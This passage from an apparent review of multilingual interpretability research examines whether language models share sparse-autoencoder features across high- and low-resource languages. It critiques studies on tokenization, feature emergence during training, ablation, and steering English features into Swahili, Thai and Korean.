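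Until it is clear how the researchers calculated these overlaps, the rise from 77% to 84% is weak evidence for or against the prediction that scarce languages share fewer features. The rise appears to contradict the prediction, since overlap with English was highest when the other languages had the least text. But the paper's written rule for assigning features to languages could not produce overlaps this large. The pattern at 90% English is also odd, because Chinese and Arabic overlap by 86.6%, while French and German, which are related and share an alphabet, overlap by 78.1%.

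### Why the models fail on Arabic prompts

The models do worse in some languages than in others, and the reason is unclear if the languages share most of their middle-layer features. The researchers used two kinds of prompt to look for the cause.

One prompt calls for the opposite of "men". Models that answer correctly activate a group of features associated with both men and women, while a competing group copies the word "men" from the prompt. When English made up 90% of the training data, the men-and-women group was missing for the Arabic prompt. It appeared once English fell to 50% and Arabic rose to 12.5%. Strengthening the men-and-women group and weakening the copying group produced the right answer in every failed case.

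The other prompt lists three sports and asks what they all are. The balanced model failed only on the Arabic version, and strengthening a group of features that promotes the word for "sports" corrected the answer. This model was trained on as much Arabic text as English, so a smaller share of training text cannot explain the failure.

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that failures come less from missing shared features than from weak activation and tokenization. The sports prompt fits that conclusion, but the antonym prompt fits it poorly, because the group of shared features was absent when Arabic was scarcest. That result directly supports the view that scarcity leaves a language with fewer shared features, though it comes from only one prompt. The corrections are less informative, because the researchers tried strengths from 1 to 30 until one worked, and pushing hard enough towards "women"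 might produce that word whatever had caused the mistake.

Even with a balanced tokenizer, an Arabic word takes 1.97 tokens on average and an English word 1.53. The researchers judged 89% of the Arabic pieces to be meaningless fragments, compared with 58% of the English ones. For example, the tokenizer splits *tafaqad* ("inspect") into *taf* and *qad*, which mean nothing on their own, but splits "reading" into "read" and "ing". The model's first few layers have to reassemble words before they can process meaning. The more a language's words are split, the weaker the direct connection from its tokens to the features that produce the answer (correlation −0.82).

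The researchers attribute the splitting to the structure of Arabic words, not to a shortage of Arabic entries in the vocabulary. If they are right, giving a low-resource language a fair share of the tokenizer's vocabulary would reduce its disadvantage but not remove it.

### How scarce is 2.5%?

The smallest share of the training mixture given to any language in these experiments is about 50 times Tamil's share of web pages and 800 times Kinyarwanda's. All five languages also have plenty of good text online, so the experiments vary the quantity of text but not its quality. The models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers acknowledge that larger ones may work differently.

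A language can be scarce in its share of the training data or in its number of tokens. The 90% English model was trained on about 89 million tokens of Arabic. If Kinyarwanda made up 0.003% of a 10-trillion-token training set, matching its share of web pages, the set would contain about 300 million tokens of Kinyarwanda. Arabic in the small model therefore has fewer tokens, even though its share is larger. Nobody knows whether share or amount matters more for features, because they change together in these experiments. Training one model for longer on the same mixture would increase the amount without changing the share.

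### Which features appear first

An early checkpoint has been trained on little text in any language, so following one model through its training is another way to study scarcity. Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, report that models first learn languages separately and then gradually link them, mainly in the middle layers, and that larger models link them more.

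*How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025, first version) describes the method for an English and Japanese model with 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder at each of six checkpoints, using equal amounts of English and Japanese text. They labelled a feature English or Japanese if at least 90% of the text that activated it most strongly was in that language, and mixed otherwise. At the start, most features were mixed, but only because they fired on random fragments. Single-language features then became more common, such as one for the word "known" and another for the Japanese word for equipment. Later, mixed features became more common again, but these responded to meaning. For example, one in the final model fires where a text in either language defines a term.

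The single-language examples come from step 10,000 of 988,240, 1% of the way through training. If the model was trained on its text once at a steady pace, it had by then processed about 6 billion tokens of Japanese, far more than many low-resource languages contribute to an entire training run. Such languages could still get past the single-language stage, because a model that has already linked English and Japanese may need much less text to connect a third language to the same features.

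This model could help settle the question. According to Inaba and colleagues, its training text includes about 0.8 billion tokens of Korean, or roughly 0.05% of the total, close to Tamil's share of web pages. Korean also has plenty of good test material. The existing dictionaries cover only English and Japanese, so the test would require training new ones that include Korean.

Because each checkpoint has its own dictionary, the study cannot follow a single feature over time. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, do this with a crosscoder trained jointly on several checkpoints. Their multilingual model is BLOOM 1B, at 6, 55 and 341 billion training tokens. They measure a feature's effect on subject–verb agreement, meaning how much its removal would shift the model's preference between the right and wrong verb form. If $E_c$ is the estimated effect at checkpoint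 $c$, that checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect is

$$\frac{|E_c|}{\sum_{c'}|E_{c'}|}$$

An English-only feature for the main verb has 78% of its total effect at the first checkpoint and 7% at the last. Bayazit and colleagues describe such features as merging into cross-lingual ones. A crosscoder can show an English feature losing influence while a shared one gains it, but it cannot show a merger, because each feature has a single activation that applies to all checkpoints. It is also only a tendency for English-only features to come first and shared ones later. A feature for relative pronouns in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish has about the same effect at all three checkpoints.

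The researchers then compared the ten most influential features for each language. By the last checkpoint, overlap had risen considerably, especially among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Arabic and Hindi overlapped least, and most of the features Hindi shared with other languages were for punctuation and brackets. One possible reason is less training text. Another is that a Hindi verb can agree with its object as well as its subject, so the task requires different features. Comparing only ten features per language may also understate the overlap.

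*Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) found that the neurons encoding grammatical properties generally overlapped more across languages as BLOOM models trained, but that the overlap sometimes dropped severely, particularly in smaller models. A count from a single checkpoint could be taken during one of those drops.

Leino and Tiedemann found that the number of language-specific neurons fell quickly at first and then rose for the rest of training, for both English and Finnish, with no sign of levelling off. Sharing between the two languages also increased early on, so a model can gain shared and language-specific neurons at the same time. The rise counts against the idea that scarce text produces identity features. If the model had many Finnish-specific neurons because it had been trained on little Finnish, their number should have fallen as it was trained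 on more.

### Models that never share a language

Comparing separately trained models can show what a model learns from each language alone. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"*, propose training one model per language, with the same architecture and budget, and a sparse autoencoder on each. They would then match features between models by how closely their activations correlate. A feature found in every model could not be the result of English text influencing how a model represents other languages. No results from this proposal appear to have been published by early December 2026.

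In the closest later experiment, reported in *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages, including Persian, Ukrainian and Indonesian. They did not use sparse autoencoders. To compare two models, they rotated one model's activations to fit the other's on 3,000 common English words, then checked where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red to white. "Wedding dress", for instance, might fall nearer to red in a model that had also learned another language.

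Mukherjee and colleagues found that adding a language to the training data shifted English concepts more than changing the random seed did, even when both models were trained on the same amount of English. The shift was largest in the middle layers, where Harrasse and colleagues found the most sharing. But the size of the effect depends on the measure. Each concept's nearest neighbours changed only slightly more than they did between seeds, and they changed less in the model's later activations than in its input embeddings. The study also used only one seed for each bilingual condition.

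These models were trained on equal amounts of English and the added language, so the experiment does not show what happens when one language is scarce. It does suggest that a shared feature may not be neutral between languages, because what a model learns in one language can alter its concepts in another. If the language with more training text has more influence, a Kinyarwanda word could activate the same feature as its English translation but carry mostly English associations. Repeating the experiment with the added language at 50%, 5% and 0.5% of the training text would test this.

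## Removing shared features or transferring them between languages

A feature that fires on both an English sentence and its Swahili translation may still affect the model's output differently in the two languages. Researchers can test this by removing the feature, swapping its strength between languages, or strengthening it where it is weak. These experiments give good evidence that some grammar features have the same function in several well-resourced languages, but the evidence for low-resource languages is much more limited.

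### Grammar features in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features that represent the same grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, in many languages. They studied Llama 3 8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya 23 8B, a model built for 23 languages. They trained a dictionary on the middle layer of each model, using mostly English text.

Thirteen of the languages are European: English, German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian, Greek, Russian, Ukrainian, Polish and Czech. The other ten are Turkish, Arabic, Hebrew, Persian, Hindi, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Chinese, Korean and Japanese. None of the 23 is low-resource by the cutoff of 0.1% of web content.

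The researchers took sentences with grammatical labels from Universal Dependencies, a multilingual collection. For each concept and language, they trained a probe to predict the label from the model's activations. They then estimated how much each feature influences the probe. Testing features one at a time would be slow, so they used an approximation:

$$\text{influence of feature } i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,(f_i' - f_i)$$

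Here $m$ is the probe's output, $f_i$ is the feature's strength on one sentence, such as "The dog barks", and $f_i'$ is its strength on a contrasting one, such as "The dogs bark". The derivative measures how much the output responds to a small change in the feature. To improve the estimate, the researchers combined derivatives from ten points between the two strengths.

They kept the 32 most influential features for each concept in each language and compared these sets between languages. The Jaccard overlap reached 0.50, or about 21 of 32 features in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in Llama and Aya, so a model does not seem to need balanced training text to share grammar features among these languages.

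Some of these features are not specific to one concept. Sets for different concepts shared 13.9% of their features on average, and the sets for singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6%. The larger overlap is unsurprising because words often mark number and gender together, as the French pronoun *il* does. Part of the overlap between languages may therefore come from features for nouns or pronouns in general.

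### Removing the shared grammar features

Brinkmann and colleagues counted a feature as multilingual if it was among the 32 most influential for a concept in at least two languages. Ablating all these features in Llama 3 reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64%. Most of the effect therefore came from features shared by many languages rather than by only a pair, such as French and Spanish.

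Some loss of accuracy was inevitable because Brinkmann and colleagues had chosen the features for their influence on the probes. A comparison with features that were influential in only one language is more informative. The researchers ablated these separately and concluded that the probes rely mainly on the shared features.

A probe, however, is a separate classifier and can use information that the language model does not. A web summary of the research, *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (2025), says the ablation damaged the model's own grammatical predictions, but the experiment measured only the probes. The experiment shows that the shared features contain most of the grammatical information the probes use. To show that the model also uses these features, an experiment would have to change the model's output by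 altering them.

### Changing the grammar of a translation

The researchers changed multilingual features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. For each concept, they picked one feature by hand and set it to a multiple of its highest observed strength. They then used a probe to check whether the translation had changed, for example from present to past tense. The probe was applied to each new translation in a separate run without any intervention.

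Changing a single feature often changed the grammar as intended, though for some concepts it often failed. It rarely changed other grammatical properties, so the effect is unlikely to come from a general disruption of the output. This is better evidence of shared function than the ablation, because changing the same feature affected the text the model wrote in several languages.

On natural sentences from FLORES, the researchers had to tune the intervention strength for each concept and language, and some outputs were nonsense. They also found that some features that strongly influenced a probe had little effect on the model's output. Similarly, a Khmer feature that predicts plural nouns well might have no role in producing them.

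### Swapping feature strengths between languages

If a feature has the same function in French and English, the model should be able to use the feature's activation strength from a French text in an English one. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* tests this with school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. It uses only problems that a model solved in all six languages, leaving 60 to 202 per model. All six languages have plenty of text, and the selection excludes the failures that matter most for low-resource languages.

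The researchers aligned the written solutions by counting back from the last token before the answer. At each aligned position, they found the features active in both languages and replaced their strengths in one solution with those from the other. They left all other features unchanged, along with whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The table shows how often this changed the model's most likely next token. The ranges cover all the layers tested in each model.

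| Model | Active features shared by two languages (%) | Top prediction changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96 | 18–63 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62 | 17–36 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51 | 13–38 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17 | 5–13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6 | 9–18 |

Gemma shared the most features, yet swapping them could change its prediction more than half the time. This was partly because a swap replaced about 114 features in Gemma but five to eight in Llama. The researchers therefore also divided the total change in the model's predictions by the number of features swapped. By this measure, Gemma's features were slightly less interchangeable than those in the layers with little sharing.

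At one Gemma layer, replacing feature strengths with those from a different problem disrupted the prediction no more than using strengths from the same problem. Shuffling the strengths among the features was about seven times as disruptive. The shared features therefore have a typical pattern of strengths, but this pattern seems to depend little on the problem. This fits the earlier finding that the most consistent shared features respond to full stops and other parts of an answer's layout.

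Two weaknesses make the disruption hard to interpret:

- **The baseline is too easy.** The same-language comparison swaps a solution with an exact copy of itself, which changes nothing. Two differently worded English solutions might also disrupt each other, and the study generated only one solution per problem in each language.
- **The scales do not match.** The researchers trained the dictionaries on rescaled activations but ran the main swaps on unscaled ones. A few very large values could then activate the same features on almost any text, which might explain part of Gemma's 90% overlap.

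The study also trained a second kind of dictionary, the geometry-invariant sparse autoencoder, to increase the overlap. Its training adds a penalty for each token $i$:

$$-\log\frac{\sum_{j \in P_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is high when tokens $i$ and $j$ activate similar features, and $P_i$ contains the other tokens in the training batch that come from the same problem as token $i$, in any language. The penalty is therefore small when a problem activates similar features in English and Russian and other problems activate different ones.

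These dictionaries made the languages look more similar at nearly every layer. But the features became more interchangeable at only 39 of 78 layers, including all 25 in the two Qwen models and none of the 16 in Gemma. Repeating the swaps on rescaled activations at six layers reversed the result at three, but not at either of the Qwen layers. Since both dictionaries describe the same model, a higher overlap score can come from the dictionary alone.

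### Strengthening English features in Swahili and Thai

*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether features from successful English or Spanish answers can improve answers in other languages. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, with existing dictionaries for layer 20. Their main target languages were Thai, Korean, Vietnamese and Swahili. They call all four low-resource, but only Swahili falls below the 0.1% cutoff.

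To choose features for Korean, for example, they took problems that the model solved in English but not in Korean. They recorded the strongest feature on each token and kept those that were strongest on at least one token in the English answers but on none in the Korean answers. They ranked these features by how many English answers each appeared in, then discarded the top half, which they expected to reflect general writing patterns, and the bottom tenth.

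While the model wrote its Korean answer, they added the same vector at every token:

$$\Delta\mathbf{h} = \alpha \sum_{i \in C} (\bar f_i^{\,\text{English}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{Korean}})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

$C$ is the set of chosen features, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a feature's direction, $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average strength in correct answers in that language, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The vector is the same for every problem, so it cannot supply a fact or intermediate result specific to one problem.

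The table gives the accuracy on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, with features taken from English.

| Language | Gemma 2 9B, before (%) | Gemma 2 9B, after (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, before (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 78.4 | 82.4 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Korean | 76.4 | 78.4 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Swahili | 75.6 | 79.2 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| Bengali | 75.6 | 81.2 | Not reported | Not reported |
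| Telugu | 74.4 | 75.6 | Not reported | Not reported |

The gains range from one extra correct answer for Korean in Qwen to 14 for Bengali. Treating the runs before and after steering as independent gives a standard error of about 3.7 points for Gemma's differences, so most of these gains could individually be due to chance. Their consistency is more persuasive, since accuracy rose in all 40 combinations of model, source language, main target language and test (this one, a harder mathematics test and a set of psychology questions).

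However, the 40 results are not independent, because they reuse the same models and problems. The researchers also don't describe using a separate set of problems to choose the features. If they chose the features on the same problems they later used to measure the gain, that could inflate the gain.

Song and colleagues report that steering closes 25–33% of the accuracy gap between the source and target languages. This figure depends heavily on the source language. In Gemma, Thai accuracy rose by 4 points with either English or Spanish features, which is 36% of the gap to English but 59% of the smaller gap to Spanish. On the psychology questions, Gemma's accuracy in Swahili rose from 8.3% to 10.3%. These questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%.

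The model's improvements did not usually come from switching to English. In 37 of the 40 combinations, the share of text in the target language changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The largest change was a fall from 99.0% to 89.7%, with Spanish features in Vietnamese.

### Comparisons with random features

If steering random features works equally well, a gain from steering the chosen ones is weak evidence that those particular features matter. Song and colleagues compared the two on the harder mathematics problems, using Gemma with English as the source language.

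| Features added | Thai (%) | Korean (%) | Vietnamese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| Chosen features | 49.2 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Random features | 47.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 |
| Most frequent candidates | 46.0 | 45.7 | 47.9 |
| Chosen features, direction reversed | 46.6 | 47.3 | 47.0 |

The results support the choice of features for Korean, where random features lowered accuracy. For Vietnamese, random features did slightly better than the chosen ones. For Thai, the chosen features added only three correct answers out of 311. The random sets contained the same number of features, but Song and colleagues do not report that they changed the activations by the same amount. If the random features changed the activations less, they would look less effective than they are.

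Suppressing the chosen features in English gives more consistent evidence. Accuracy fell from 56.9% to 54.0% with the features chosen for Thai, 50.2% for Korean and 52.1% for Vietnamese. Suppressing random features lowered it to about 55% each time. The chosen features seem to matter for solving the problems in English, but this doesn't show that they have the same role in the other languages.

The comparisons leave out Swahili and Telugu, the two languages with the least text. Swahili does have a comparison with a dense steering vector, which is calculated from the raw activations without a dictionary. On MGSM, the dense vector raised Gemma's accuracy to 80.0%, slightly more than the 79.2% from English features. The chosen features did better in the other 11 comparisons, so the dictionary may help in general, but there is little sign that it is needed for Swahili.

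Features chosen for one language also helped others. Features chosen for Korean raised Bengali accuracy from 75.6% to 78.8%, as did features chosen for Thai. Song and colleagues infer that the languages under-use partly different sets of features. The gain could also be a general effect of changing the activations, regardless of which features are chosen. Testing a random set of features in Bengali could help rule this out.

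### Steering can work for the wrong reason

Even a feature that reliably improves answers may not represent reasoning. It might make the model write longer solutions, use a familiar format or follow the instructions more closely. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) show how easily comparing texts can select such features. They ranked features by how much more strongly each feature fired on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text, then tried to activate the top 100 without any reasoning.

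Inserting a few associated words into ordinary text made 45% to 90% of these features fire more strongly, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The researchers then used a language model to help look for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining features. All 248 could fire on text without reasoning and could stay off when reasoning was reworded. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down".

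Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity favors features for common words over features for the reasoning around them. A common word like "wait" can correspond to a single direction, so a sparse dictionary can represent it with one feature. The reasoning around it varies along many directions and needs many weak features, which the training penalty tends to turn off.

Strengthening three of the highest-ranked features in Gemma 3 12B either lowered accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions or left it unchanged. This weakens the case for calling them reasoning features, but it is not conclusive, because strengthening a useful feature too much could also make answers worse.

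The features that Song and colleagues examined could have a similar problem. Of the 28 chosen for Korean, three were active only on the English words "of", "the" and "to". The other 25 were active in both languages, including one for "make" and its Korean equivalent and another for "per" and the slash sign. These 25 seem to represent shared word meanings, which may be useful in mathematics, but there is little evidence that they represent steps of reasoning.

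Random changes to a model's activations can also affect its output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted a measure of social events in generated stories by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two steering strengths. The intended direction's effects were 24 and 34 points larger. A random direction is therefore a useful comparison, but more than one is needed to measure how much their effects vary.

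Most steering effects may still be specific to the chosen direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares dense steering vectors with random directions of the same length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and directions that disrupt unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors do. The steering vectors changed the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three controls had almost no effect. Applying these controls to the Swahili experiment would show whether its gains depend on the chosen features.

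### Under-used or absent

Song and colleagues conclude that part of the gap between languages comes from computations the model already has but activates too weakly. If strengthening a shared feature helps in Swahili and a well-matched control does not, that would be good evidence for their view. Strengthening the feature can help only if the rest of the model is able to use the feature's direction in Swahili.

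The evidence that the features are weaker in Korean is less convincing. The feature for "make" reached a strength of 46.3 on the English word and only 12.2 on its Korean equivalent. However, the method selects features that were never the strongest on any token in the failed Korean answers, which biases the selection towards features that are weak in Korean. It also compares correct English answers with incorrect Korean ones, so a difference could come from either the language or the correctness of the answer. Comparing correct and incorrect answers within Korean would separate the two effects.

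Qwen's results in Swahili suggest a limit to this explanation. The model solved 95.2% of the MGSM problems in English and 15.2% in Swahili, and steering closed only 6% of that gap. Gemma already solved three-quarters of the problems in Swahili, and steering closed 26% of its gap with English. Steering may therefore help most when the model already understands the language fairly well. When it doesn't, the model may lack the necessary features, or Swahili words may fail to activate them at the right points, which a constant vector cannot correct.

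Copying a model's full activation vector avoids having to choose features. *Language Defaults Before Content* tests this on sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated badly into English from Kashmiri, Khmer and other languages. At layer 17, copying the last token's vector from a successful translation of the same sentence from another language raised the average score by 1.8 points out of 100. Copying it from a different sentence lowered the score by 2.4. The model can therefore use some content from the other language, but copying one vector improves the translation very little.

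Copying helped much more with multiple-choice questions, some of them in Khmer or Nepali, but the copied vector may already contain the answer. The later layers could then use that answer even if the model had extracted no meaning from the Khmer text. The result suggests that the failure happens before those layers, but it doesn't show whether the relevant features were weak or absent.

A failed intervention is also ambiguous because the feature may have another role in the target language, the chosen strength may be wrong, or the dictionary may represent the feature badly. *Multilingual Steering by Design* argues that English-only dictionaries represent links between languages weakly, which makes steering with them unreliable. When Sin and colleagues fine-tuned a model to activate features more strongly in Malayalam, its accuracy did not clearly improve, but the training may have changed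 more than those features.

A more direct test would be to suppress the chosen features while the model solves problems in Swahili. If the features are present but under-used, suppressing them should make the model fail some problems it now solves, and should lower accuracy more than suppressing random features of equal strength. If Swahili accuracy stays the same while English accuracy falls, the model probably solves the Swahili problems in some other way.
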